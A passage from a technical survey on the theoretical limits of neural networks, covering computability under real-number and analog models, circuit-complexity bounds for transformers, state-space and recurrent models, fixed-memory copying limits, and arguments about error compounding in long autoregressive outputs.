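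When all the numbers are real, a single BSS machine can solve basis pursuit for every matrix of a given size, every set of measurements for which a solution exists and every positive $\varepsilon$. The same holds for the ordinary lasso, which squares the distance term. It does not hold directly for the square-root lasso, because a BSS machine cannot compute square roots exactly, although a digital computer can approximate them to any desired accuracy. One of the two theorems thus requires exact answers, while the other requires approximations with a guaranteed error.

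MRI uses complex numbers, and the absolute value of a complex number contains a square root, so the proof fails for the original form of basis pursuit. Boche and colleagues make the problem solvable on a BSS machine by replacing the absolute value with the sum of the absolute values of the real and imaginary parts. The modified problem is still unsolvable on a digital computer. They also offer a polynomial that approximates the original objective, but its minimum may lie elsewhere, and they have no bound on how far away. The result for BSS machines is therefore weaker for complex numbers, the case closest to medical practice.

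Tarski's procedure and its successors are too slow for many applications. The theorems concern only whether some finite procedure exists, not how fast it runs.

### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen had already studied inverse problems for a broader class of algorithms in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022). They ask whether any training algorithm can find accurate neural networks for problems where such networks provably exist. For every whole number $K$ above 2, they construct well-conditioned problems for which no algorithm can reliably produce a network with $K$ correct digits, even if it uses random numbers. An algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits on these problems only if there is no limit on the amount of training data, while a limited amount is enough for $K-2$ digits.

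If $K$ is 10, hardly any user would notice the barrier, but if $K$ is 3, the third digit is out of reach. In both cases, a proof that a good network exists does not guarantee that training can find it. For language models, the gap between what a network can express and what it can learn usually concerns particular training methods, but here no method can close it.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a related limit with a narrower cause. It shows that for many simple problems of sorting inputs into categories, training networks of one fixed architecture produces classifiers that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist. Because this limit depends on fixing the architecture in advance, a different training procedure could avoid it on the same hardware.

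The barrier that Colbrook, Antun and Hansen found also applies to BSS machines that receive their inputs as a series of approximations. Boche and colleagues accept this in their paper on BSS machines, but object that such inputs deprive the machine of its main strength. Both results are correct for their own model, but approximate inputs are more realistic for a scanner because a sensor has limited accuracy before any processing begins. The argument about the two coefficients also applies to any device that must produce an output after receiving finitely many approximations, regardless of how it computes.

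### What noise does to an ideal analog network

*A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarises how the computational power of recurrent neural networks depends on their weights, when those weights are exact numbers. With whole-number weights, the networks are equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. With fractions as weights, they can simulate any Turing machine. With arbitrary real weights, they can compute functions that no Turing machine can.

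Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag established the last result in the 1990s. According to *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), they proved that such networks are equivalent to Turing machines with advice. Advice is extra information that the machine receives without having to compute it. It depends only on the length of the input and need not be computable.

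A single weight can record which programs eventually stop. Its $n$-th binary digit is 1 if program $n$, in a numbered list of all programs, stops and 0 if it does not. A network that can read this digit can solve the halting problem for program $n$. But for program 1,000, it needs a weight that is correct to 1,000 binary digits, or about 300 decimal places. The best atomic clocks, among the most accurate instruments ever built, are accurate to about 18 decimal places.

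Somebody would also have to set the weight. Training on a digital computer produces computable weights, and a network with such weights can compute only what a digital computer can. Even if a physical quantity happened to have the right digits, nobody could verify it, because no program can check them all. The network's extra power comes from the information stored in its weights, and analog processing only gives access to it.

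Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that noise removes this power. Their model is a device of fixed size whose internal values stay within a limited range, with random noise disturbing them at every step. The device must give the right answer with a probability safely above one half. Even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces it to a finite automaton, because noise blurs nearby values together and the device can reliably distinguish only a finite number of states.

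This places noisy analog networks below Turing machines, but the comparison is a little unfair. A digital computer with fixed memory is also a finite automaton, and a Turing machine is more powerful only because its tape is unlimited. An analog device with error correction and expandable memory could match a digital computer. Noise rules out the advantage over digital machines that depended on infinitely many digits.

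Boche and colleagues call the BSS machine an idealised model and write that the effects of noise still need study. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok later added, in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* (2024), that analog computing has no universally accepted mathematical model, and they called for models with error correction. Maass and Orponen's result gives good reason to expect that a realistic model will not preserve the advantage of exact numbers.

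### Quantum computers save time

The state of a quantum computer with $n$ qubits consists of $2^n$ complex numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each possible measurement result. Every operation changes the amplitudes according to a known rule. An ordinary program can therefore store approximate amplitudes, apply the same rules and calculate the probabilities to any accuracy. If a quantum computer could solve the halting problem with a probability safely above one half, this program could solve it too.

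The simulation soon becomes impractical as qubits are added. Fifty qubits have about $10^{15}$ amplitudes, and 300 have about $10^{90}$, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But computability proofs allow unlimited time and storage, so they apply however large the simulation is. As with the biased coin, the one exception in principle is an operation that depends on an uncomputable number, here an angle. Engineers cannot deliberately set such an angle, and noise would limit how many of its digits anyone could read.

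Quantum hardware does change some limits on running time. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the prime factors of a large number in polynomial time on a quantum computer, while every known method for ordinary computers takes much longer. Lov Grover's algorithm searches an unsorted collection in a number of steps proportional to the square root of the number of items, so a trillion items require roughly a million steps. However, the number of steps still grows exponentially if each additional symbol in a puzzle doubles the number of candidates.

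A limit proved for polynomial-time computation on classical hardware may therefore not hold for a particular task on quantum hardware. But the diagonal argument against polynomial-time models can be adapted to quantum models, because a program can also list the quantum programs with polynomial step limits.

### Rounding makes the problem computable

Digital engineers avoid exact real numbers by quantizing them, which means replacing a continuous range with separate values, such as all numbers with four decimal places. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) examines how quantization affects the limits of classification and training.

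A classifier that divides an unbroken range of exact real inputs into two classes is never computable, for the same reason as the step function. The difficulty is at the border between the classes. If one class contains the numbers between 0 and 1 and the other those between 2 and 3, a program can classify any input by comparing it with 1.5. If the inputs are whole numbers within fixed bounds, every classifier is computable, because a table can list each input with its class. Such a table is of little practical use, since for greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades it would need about $10^{1888}$ entries.

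Quantization also helps with training. For any learning algorithm that uses exact real parameters, there is a computable network that it cannot recover exactly from any dataset of a given size. With whole-number parameters, an algorithm can always find a network that matches every training example, and another can recover a network's behaviour on all whole-number inputs, given a suitable dataset. Even with real parameters, an algorithm can match the training examples to within a small error, so these barriers depend heavily on requiring exact results. However, Boche and colleagues do not offer the algorithms as practical training methods.

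Rounding also changes the problem. If the original function is not computable, no program can determine for every input whether the rounded version stays within a small enough error of it. For example, a computer can solve the rounded version of an image-reconstruction problem, but it cannot guarantee in general that the answer is close to the solution of the continuous problem.

### Language models work with finite strings

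For a language model, the problem is already discrete, because the model receives one finite string of tokens and returns another. Images and recordings reach it as pixels and sound samples with a limited number of levels, and the hardware stores its parameters with a fixed number of bits. The theorems about real numbers therefore do not apply directly to language models. If inputs and outputs have a maximum length, a finite table is again enough in principle. Otherwise, the limits are the ones that already apply to programs on finite strings.

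A user can still ask about real numbers in words, for example by pasting in a program $P$ and asking whether the number $\delta$ defined above is greater than zero. This is the halting problem in another form, so the theory of real numbers adds no new obstacle. If the user instead writes the two coefficients of the measurement problem as fractions, an ordinary computer can compare them exactly. Tarski's method also works on digital hardware if all the numbers are fractions. A language model with a code interpreter could use it to solve small cases of basis pursuit, but large ones would take far too long.

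The main argument for building AI on other hardware is energy. In the 2024 paper on trustworthy deep learning, Boche and colleagues note that digital computers use more energy as the number of operations rises, and they consider analog components promising if those components can tolerate faults better. They also mention neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from biological nervous systems. Some of these chips are digital, including Intel's Loihi 2, which can therefore compute only computable functions.

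Work on language models for these chips has the same aim. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2. In preliminary results, they reported up to three times the throughput and half the energy use of transformer models on a small graphics processor. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM trained language models to tolerate the noise and low precision of analog chips. They compared these models with digital ones that use 4-bit weights, aiming to match their accuracy. Neither group claims that its hardware can compute anything a digital computer cannot.

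## Which limits belong to the transformer, and which do its rivals share?

With enough time and storage, all ordinary computers can compute the same functions, so limits that differ between architectures must come from depth, memory or speed. A transformer that answers without intermediate steps has a fixed depth, which probably prevents it from tracking a long series of dependent changes. Common state-space models share this limit, but some newer recurrent networks do not, and a chain of thought removes it for transformers. Recurrent models have a separate limit, because their fixed-size memory cannot hold an arbitrarily long text.

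### Following swaps with a fixed number of layers

Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists swaps, such as "swap places 1 and 3, then places 3 and 5". The task is to find where each ball ends up. A person would track the current arrangement, one of 120 possible, and update it after every swap, so 1,000 swaps would take 1,000 successive steps.

A team can finish sooner if each member combines two neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement and the team then combines the results in pairs until one is left. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, while a transformer's number of layers stays fixed.

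Some tasks need no extra rounds. If every instruction either flips a light switch or leaves it alone, only the number of flips matters, and a circuit can count them in a fixed number of steps. When the instructions swap objects, the order matters too. A ball that starts in place 1 ends up in place 3 if the text swaps places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, but in place 2 if the swaps come in the opposite order. Mathematicians have still found circuits of fixed depth that can track up to four objects, but they have found none for five.

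Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, prove that a transformer with logarithmic precision that answers without generating intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The fixed-depth circuits that define this class contain majority gates. Each transformer layer mainly compares pairs of vectors and adds up many weighted vectors. Majority gates can do both in a fixed number of steps because each gate can take any number of inputs. A fixed number of layers therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, however long the text is.

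The team's method corresponds to a circuit whose gates have at most two inputs and whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. The problems such circuits can solve form the class NC1, which contains all of TC0. In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a fixed-depth solution to it would give fixed-depth solutions to every other problem in the class. Most theorists believe TC0 differs from NC1, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can track swaps in texts of every length.

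More precise arithmetic is unlikely to help. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) proves the same bound for transformers with far more precision than any practical system could use. But the bound does not give the length at which a particular model must fail, and a transformer could still be right about most lists of swaps.

The wording of a task can also affect how hard it is. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that tracking a chess game is as hard as tracking five objects as they are swapped, if the text gives only the starting and target square of each move. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier. So a proof about swaps does not automatically apply to every story in which objects change hands.

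### State-space models have the same limit

A state-space model appears well suited to this task, since it updates a memory after every token. If $h_i$ is the memory after token $i$ and $x_i$ represents that token, the update is

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. But the same memory can also be written as a sum in which no term depends on an earlier memory:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left(A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\right) B_j x_j .$$

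The only part of this formula that might require great depth is the product of matrices. S4, an early state-space model, uses the same matrix for every token, so the product is a power of one matrix. Mamba, a widely used successor, uses diagonal matrices, whose only nonzero entries lie on the diagonal, so multiplying them means multiplying the matching entries. Merrill and colleagues prove that TC0 circuits can compute both kinds of product. S4 and Mamba therefore cannot track swaps among five objects either, unless TC0 equals NC1. Diagonal matrices also give the same product in any order, so they are a poor fit for a task where order matters.

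Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers each model needed to exceed 90% accuracy on tasks of this kind. A one-layer recurrent network succeeded at every length they tested, and so did a version of S4 whose full matrix depends on the current token. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers often needed the most.

But the same thing happened on a task that TC0 circuits can solve. Either these architectures cannot do everything such circuits can, or training fails to find the solution. The experiments show a weakness but do not confirm that the TC0 bound causes it.

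### Recurrent networks that can track swaps

A recurrent network can overcome this limit with richer matrices. In DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose memory is itself a matrix, the update uses

$$A = I - \beta\, k k^{\top},$$

where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing, $k$ is a vector of length one and $\beta$ is a number, both of which depend on the current token. If $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1,0,-1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$, multiplying by $A$ exchanges entries 1 and 3 and leaves the others alone. This is exactly a swap. With $\beta = 1$, the same update replaces both entries with their average, so the information about which was which is gone.

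A DeltaNet with fixed precision cannot track whether a light switch is on or off if $\beta$ must stay between 0 and 1, but it can if the range extends to 2. The general condition concerns eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions. Tracking a switch requires a negative eigenvalue, which reverses the sign. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) adds that counting modulo 3 requires products of matrices with non-real eigenvalues, which correspond to rotations. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes DeltaProduct, an extension that applies several updates per token and further improves state tracking.

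DeltaNet remains easy to train in parallel. The product of two matrices is a matrix of the same size, so hardware can combine updates in pairs. A classical recurrent network applies a nonlinear function after each update, for example by setting negative numbers to zero. A long series of such updates can't, in general, be reduced to a compact form, so the hardware has to carry them out more or less in order.

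*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how deep a circuit must be to run each kind of network if its gates have only a few inputs, as in real hardware. For 64,000 to a million tokens, a transformer needs a depth proportional to about 16 to 20. A network with linear updates needs at most about three times that depth. A network with nonlinear updates probably needs a depth proportional to 256 to 400, although this estimate depends on an open problem about circuits.

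Merrill and Sabharwal speculated in 2022 that any architecture as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The newer results support only part of this. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, another recurrent design with linear updates, can track five objects with slightly more depth, so a model can have that ability and still be trained in parallel. But if a standard conjecture holds, no network with linear updates can solve the harder problem of following arrows through an arbitrarily large graph. Networks with nonlinear updates can, and if their precision grows as a fixed power of the input length, they can solve even the hardest polynomial-time problems.

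Merrill and colleagues also trained small models on graphs with up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 300. All the architectures did well on the smaller graphs, but only the nonlinear network remained almost perfect on the larger ones. On a task that requires multiplying many matrices, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear network did far better than the transformer and Mamba. These results fit the theory well, but they are weak evidence about large language models because each model learned a single artificial task.

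Researchers are trying to make nonlinear updates more efficient. *M²RNN* (2026) proposes a nonlinear network whose memory is a matrix. According to *ParaTTT* (2026), this network still has to process tokens in sequence during training. Other methods guess all the memory states at once, then correct the guess repeatedly. Each correction is a linear problem that hardware can process in parallel, and the number of corrections needed depends on how predictably the network behaves.

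*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* also describes diagonal models with complex numbers that can in theory track three objects but often fail to learn a method that works on longer sequences.

### Chain of thought adds successive steps

The 2022 theorem explicitly excludes models that take their own output as input, as transformers do in a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, a transformer can solve the swap problem by generating the new arrangement after every swap. Each step requires only the previous arrangement and the next swap, so a fixed number of layers is enough, but the transformer needs as many steps as there are swaps.

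*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many chain-of-thought steps it takes. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can imitate any finite automaton, including one that tracks five objects. If it grows with the square of the length, a transformer can decide whether one node in a graph leads to another. If it can be any fixed power of the length, transformers can solve exactly the polynomial-time problems, as mentioned earlier.

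The proof uses a chain of thought to record a Turing machine's run. Each new token stores one step, including the symbol written and the direction in which the machine moves. The transformer reads the current tape cell by using attention to look up the most recent step that changed it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly proves that $T$ chain-of-thought steps are enough to simulate a circuit with $T$ gates.

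*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that transformers stay within TC0 if the number of chain-of-thought steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that a polynomial number of meaningless filler tokens lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0, but none outside it. The filler tokens are all present from the start, so they add parallel computation but no sequential steps.

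Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs simplified attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling vectors. Haotian Ye of Stanford University, who proved a related result with colleagues, cautions in Quanta Magazine that real models may not solve such problems even with a chain of thought, because how much of this ability they acquire depends on their training. The chain of thought can also be too long to be practical. A method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 100 million tokens of reasoning for an input of 10,000 tokens.

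### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it produces a token. It can solve the swap problem by the team's method, using a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the input length. A million swaps would take a small multiple of twenty loops, compared with a million steps in a chain of thought. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that logarithmic growth in the number of loops is also enough to tell whether a graph has a path from one node to another.

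*To CoT or To Loop?* (2025) proves that $T$ loops give a transformer the same power as a depth-$T$ circuit of majority gates, if the circuit can differ for each input length. Diffusion models also process a text repeatedly, but how far this result applies to them depends on how one defines their rounds of refinement.

The comparison with loops also makes the TC0 bound less important in practice. If two layers are enough for each round of pairing, an ordinary transformer with 80 layers could carry out 40 rounds and so combine about a trillion swaps, far more than fit into any current input. A transformer of fixed depth can't solve the problem at every length, but a deep one may never receive an input long enough to make it fail. However, the experiments with S4, Mamba and transformers suggest that training often doesn't find the solutions that a model's depth allows.

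In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that progress on many important problems requires more successive steps of computation, not just more parallel computation. They call a problem inherently serial if polynomial-size circuits cannot solve it with depth bounded by any fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. Tracking five objects is not serial in this sense, because parallel processors can do it in logarithmically many rounds, although Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal call the same task "inherently sequential".

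One example is Rule 110, which updates a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. Eight fixed rules determine a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell after many updates is among the hardest polynomial-time problems, so it is serial if any polynomial-time problem is. Liu and colleagues extend the hypothesis to colliding bodies, long-term decisions and mathematical questions.

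Liu and colleagues write that transformers are "provably incapable" of solving serial problems in general. The proof depends on the conjecture that some polynomial-time problems are serial, and it applies only to transformers that answer without intermediate steps. Their comparison of methods lists recurrent networks, repeated layers and chain of thought as ways to solve serial problems. They acknowledge that many individual cases may have shortcuts and that an approximate answer is often good enough. The hypothesis is best read as advice about which kind of computation to add, and it gives no reason to expect that language models will stop improving.

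### A fixed memory cannot copy every text

Recurrent networks and state-space models have to summarise everything they have read in a memory of fixed size. A simple counting argument limits what they can do with it. Suppose the memory has 8 million bits and the vocabulary contains 131,072 tokens, which is $2^{17}$, so that each random token carries 17 bits. A string of $k$ random tokens can take $2^{17k}$ different forms, but the memory has only $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible states. If

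$$17k > 8{,}000{,}000,$$

at least two strings must leave the memory in the same state. The model then continues in the same way after both, so it cannot copy both correctly. The limit is 470,588 tokens.

Accuracy falls quickly beyond that point. Strings that are one token longer carry 8,000,013 bits, so the model can copy at most one in 8,192 ($2^{13}$) of them. Choosing tokens at random does not improve the average. The argument assumes nothing about training or the update rule, so it applies to Mamba, DeltaNet and nonlinear networks.

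A chain of thought does not help here. A transformer can attend to every token it has produced, but a model with a fixed memory has to store its chain of thought in the same 8 million bits. Once it has processed the text, everything it generates depends on that memory alone.

Ordinary text is easier to store because it is more predictable. If a model could compress each token to 4 bits, the same memory would hold about two million tokens. Developers can also build a larger memory or let the model read the text again. The theorem sets a strict limit for a given memory, but it does not rule out recurrent models for any particular length of text.

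Transformers avoid the problem by storing vectors for every token, so their memory grows with the input. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved in *Repeat After Me* (2024) that a two-layer transformer can copy random strings whose length grows exponentially with the size of the model. They also found that trained transformers copied text and retrieved information from it much better than trained state-space models.

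*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) argues for combining the two architectures because recurrent layers can track changes and attention layers can retrieve exact details from far back in the text.

### Two facts in one layer

The theorem by Peng and colleagues about chaining facts is also a counting argument. Suppose a prompt lists the fathers of 1,000 people and a date for each father, and the question is which date belongs to Chopin's father. In a single attention layer, the question determines how much weight each fact receives. The question doesn't name the father, so the layer has to weight the dates the same way whoever he is.

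All the information about dates must pass through the sums that the attention heads compute. Since any of the 1,000 people could be the father, these sums must preserve the whole list. If there are also 1,000 possible dates, the list takes about 10,000 bits. A layer with 32 heads, each passing on 128 numbers and a total weight at 16 bits apiece, can carry about 66,000 bits. This is enough for 1,000 people, but not for a list of 10,000 people with 10,000 possible dates, which would take about 133,000 bits.

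A second layer can remove the obstacle, because the first can find the father and the second can then look up his date. A recurrent model is limited by its memory. If the question comes last, the model must already have stored the answers for all 1,000 people, and extra layers help only if they add memory. Quanta Magazine notes that state-space models have similar limitations on such tasks, but a transformer needs more depth, while a recurrent model needs more memory or an earlier question.

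### Can a faster mechanism replace attention?

Attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. With Mamba and other alternatives, the work grows roughly in proportion to the length. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Josh Alman and Hantao Yu examined whether a model must lose some ability to save this work.

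Alman and Yu study the problem of finding the two most similar documents in a collection of $n$. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs. Alman and Yu prove that a transformer can solve this problem. They also prove that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis is true, no algorithm can solve it in time proportional to $n^{2-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta$ above zero. The hypothesis is a well-known conjecture that, roughly, no method for solving certain logic puzzles is much faster than trying every combination.

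The bound applies to every program that solves the problem, including faster versions of attention, so any model that takes less than quadratic time must fail on some collections of documents. The bound is on total time, so it does not rule out a model that is fast on each pass but makes enough passes over the documents to take as long as a transformer. It also allows constant-factor speedups, such as an alternative that is always ten times faster than attention.

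Few prompts require comparing every pair of documents. The theorem is good evidence that attention and the substitutes that use less compute are not interchangeable, but only measured scaling laws can show whether the substitutes are worse at predicting ordinary text.

### How many outputs can prompts produce?

A further counting argument concerns the prompt. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, call an output accessible if some prompt makes the model produce it when it always picks the most probable next token. They allow "soft" prompts, which are lists of arbitrary vectors and need not correspond to words. If a prompt has $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers, each number lies between $-r$ and $r$, and the model cannot distinguish differences smaller than $\varepsilon$, the number of accessible outputs is at most

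$$\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

For example, suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers and the model can distinguish 256 values of each. A vector then carries 8,000 bits, enough to select any string of up to 470 tokens at 17 bits per token. Two vectors raise the limit to 941 tokens. Beyond the limit, the share of accessible strings falls by a factor of 131,072 with each additional token.

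Meyer and colleagues tested this on models from the Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. They kept each model fixed and adjusted one to five prompt vectors until the model reproduced a given text or the search failed. The texts were book passages and random strings, 20 for each combination of prompt length and text length. For a given number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to some text length and then dropped sharply. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The models could reproduce longer book passages than random strings, probably because book passages are easier to predict.

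In the paper's own comparison, the theoretical limit differs from the measurements by a factor of 4.56 to 20.4, depending on the model and on the estimate of the space that the vectors occupy, although the abstract puts it within a factor of 10. Even with the tightest estimate, two of the seven models have factors slightly above 10. Part of the gap may come from the search, which can miss a prompt that exists. The experiments support the linear growth well, but they do not establish how close the bound is to the true limit.

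Most of this has little to do with transformers. A model of any architecture that always picks the most probable token gives one output for each ordinary text prompt, so it cannot produce more distinct outputs than there are prompts. Meyer and colleagues note that their bounds extend to other architectures with limited precision and bounded internal values, perhaps including Mamba.

They also claim a stronger result, that every transformer has only finitely many accessible outputs even with prompts of any length. This proof also assumes that the model cannot distinguish prompts whose vectors have nearly the same overall distribution, however long the prompts are. In the example with 1,000 numbers and 256 values, the resulting limit, the length beyond which most strings must be inaccessible, is a number with more than 2,400 digits.

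Meyer and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy dropped abruptly on longer ones. These lengths are so far below the theoretical limit that the theorem cannot explain the failures. Training on short strings is a more plausible cause. The researchers leave a real test of the theorem to future work.

The paper's proof covers only a model that always picks the most probable token, though its introduction claims that no "inference strategy" can make a model generate an inaccessible sequence. A model that samples its output can still generate one, with a probability of at most 50%.

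### Limits by architecture

In the table below, "proved" includes proofs about slightly idealised versions of an architecture, and "conditional" means that the result depends on an unproved conjecture. Models without a chain of thought read the input once. The hardest polynomial-time problems are those that every other polynomial-time problem can be reduced to, such as predicting Rule 110. The hybrid combines DeltaNet layers with attention layers. The memory of architectures with attention grows with the input, so the counting argument about copying does not apply to them. It is not known whether fixed precision imposes a similar limit.

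| Architecture | Tracks five objects at any length | Solves the hardest polynomial-time problems | Copies strings of any length | Finds the most similar pair of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer that answers at once | no (conditional) | no (conditional) | open at fixed precision | yes (proved) |
| Transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | open at fixed precision | yes (proved) |
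| Looped transformer with logarithmically many loops | yes (proved) | no (conditional) | open at fixed precision | yes (proved) |
| S4 and Mamba | no (conditional) | no (conditional) | no (proved) | no (conditional) |
| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | yes (proved) | no (conditional) | no (proved) | no (conditional) |
| Nonlinear recurrent network with logarithmic precision | yes (proved) | no (conditional) | no (proved) | no (conditional) |
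| Hybrid | yes (proved) | no (conditional) | open at fixed precision | yes (proved) |

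## Must errors pile up in long outputs?

In theory, a chain of thought lets a transformer carry out long calculations, but a single uncorrected error can make the result wrong. A well-known argument holds that long answers from autoregressive models are almost always wrong because every token adds some risk of error. This follows if the risk per token never falls and the model can never repair a mistake. Models that revise their reasoning don't meet these conditions, and a system built from a small language model has completed more than a million steps without an error.

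### A fixed risk with every token

The argument owes its fame to Yann LeCun, who was then a leading researcher at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, defines $e$ as the probability that any given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n .$$

If $e$ is 0.01, this is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still held this view in September 2025.

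Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, says the formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun himself calls independence "a very strong assumption".

Independence matters less than it seems. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is wrong, given that all earlier tokens are right. The probability of a text without any error is then

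$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

whether or not the errors are independent. If $e_t$ never falls below $e$, this product is at most $(1-e)^n$. A flawless long text therefore requires a risk that is tiny from the start or shrinks as the text goes on.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the risk of error does shrink for most tokens, because the growing context makes them easier to predict. They say that only "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, keep a substantial error rate. They suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, but the measurement they cite shows only that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the chance of an error-free output still decays exponentially, though more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have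 not fitted their model to data.

The premise about repair depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, then corrects the result to 408. If $e$ counts every wrong token, the formula treats this answer as a failure even though its final result is correct. The answer contains no errors if $e$ counts only tokens after which no correct ending is possible. The premise then holds by definition, but LeCun gives no measurement of this stricter error rate. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar reply that the probability of error can rise during a chain of thought and then fall when the model revises its answer.

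Miranda proposes a model in which the text is either on track or off track. If it leaves the track with probability $e$ at each step and returns with probability $r$, the chance of being on track levels off at $r/(e+r)$. Miranda suggests comparing this model with LeCun's on systems that include an automatic checker, but reports no results yet. The table below shows how much the assumptions matter. Its last row gives the chance that the text is on track at the end, while the other rows give the chance that every token is right.

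| Assumption | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk of 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| Risk of 1% that halves after every 100 tokens | 37% | 13% | 13% |
| Risk of 1% for 9% of tokens, none for the rest | 91% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Constant risk of 1%, with a 10% chance of recovery at each step | 91% | 91% | 91% |

### Majumdar's theorems

Majumdar formalizes the argument around sequence fidelity, $F$, the probability that an output of $L$ tokens lies within a set tolerance of a reference answer. The measure of distance depends on the task. For code, it could be the number of failed tests.

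Proposition 4 holds for any order of generation, because it concerns missing information:

$$1-F \;\ge\; \frac{H-\log_2(2N)}{L\log_2|V|} - R^* .$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty about the reference answer in bits, $N$ is the largest number of possible reference answers that one output can satisfy, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $R^*$ is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt can resolve. Suppose the answer is a string of 100 random tokens at 17 bits each, only an exact match counts and the prompt resolves half of the uncertainty. The model must then fail at least about half the time. For ordinary text at 4 bits per token, the fraction is 0.23, so the bound sets no minimum failure rate when the prompt resolves a quarter of the uncertainty or more.

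Proposition 5 concerns the accumulation of errors. It assumes that at every step, as long as the output is still acceptable, the next token has a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ of ruining it even after a perfect beginning. It follows that

$$F \le e^{-\varepsilon L},$$

which is again about 37% for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 tokens. The proof does not need independent errors. But it keeps a minimum risk at every step, and it also assumes what Majumdar calls monotonicity: adding tokens to two texts never brings them closer together. Later tokens therefore cannot undo an earlier error.

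Monotonicity suits a task in which every token matters, such as copying a password, but not a chain of thought if only the final answer matters. It can even fail for code judged by the tests it fails, because a later definition of a Python function replaces an earlier one, so adding a few lines can fix a faulty program.

Majumdar also considers distances that ignore paraphrases and grow only when an error in meaning makes it impossible to get back to the right answer. With such a distance, $\varepsilon$ is the rate of irreparable errors, and the theorem assumes that it never falls below a fixed positive level. Neither of the paper's two numerical illustrations measures this rate.

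A further part of Proposition 5 deals with drift, the distance between the output so far and the matching part of the reference answer. A text that has drifted has used up some of its tolerance, so the next mistake is more likely to be fatal. If $G$ is the total extra risk over the whole text, the proposition multiplies the bound by

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-G}\right]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all outputs. As printed, this bound is too strong. A model that gets each token wrong with an independent probability of 1% produces 100 correct tokens 36.6% of the time, but the formula allows at most about 22%. The reason is that $G$ keeps growing after a text has already failed. The inequality from which Majumdar derives the result supports only $\gamma e^{-\varepsilon L/2}$, which gives a correct limit of 37.0%.

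### Does an error spread further in a poem than in code?

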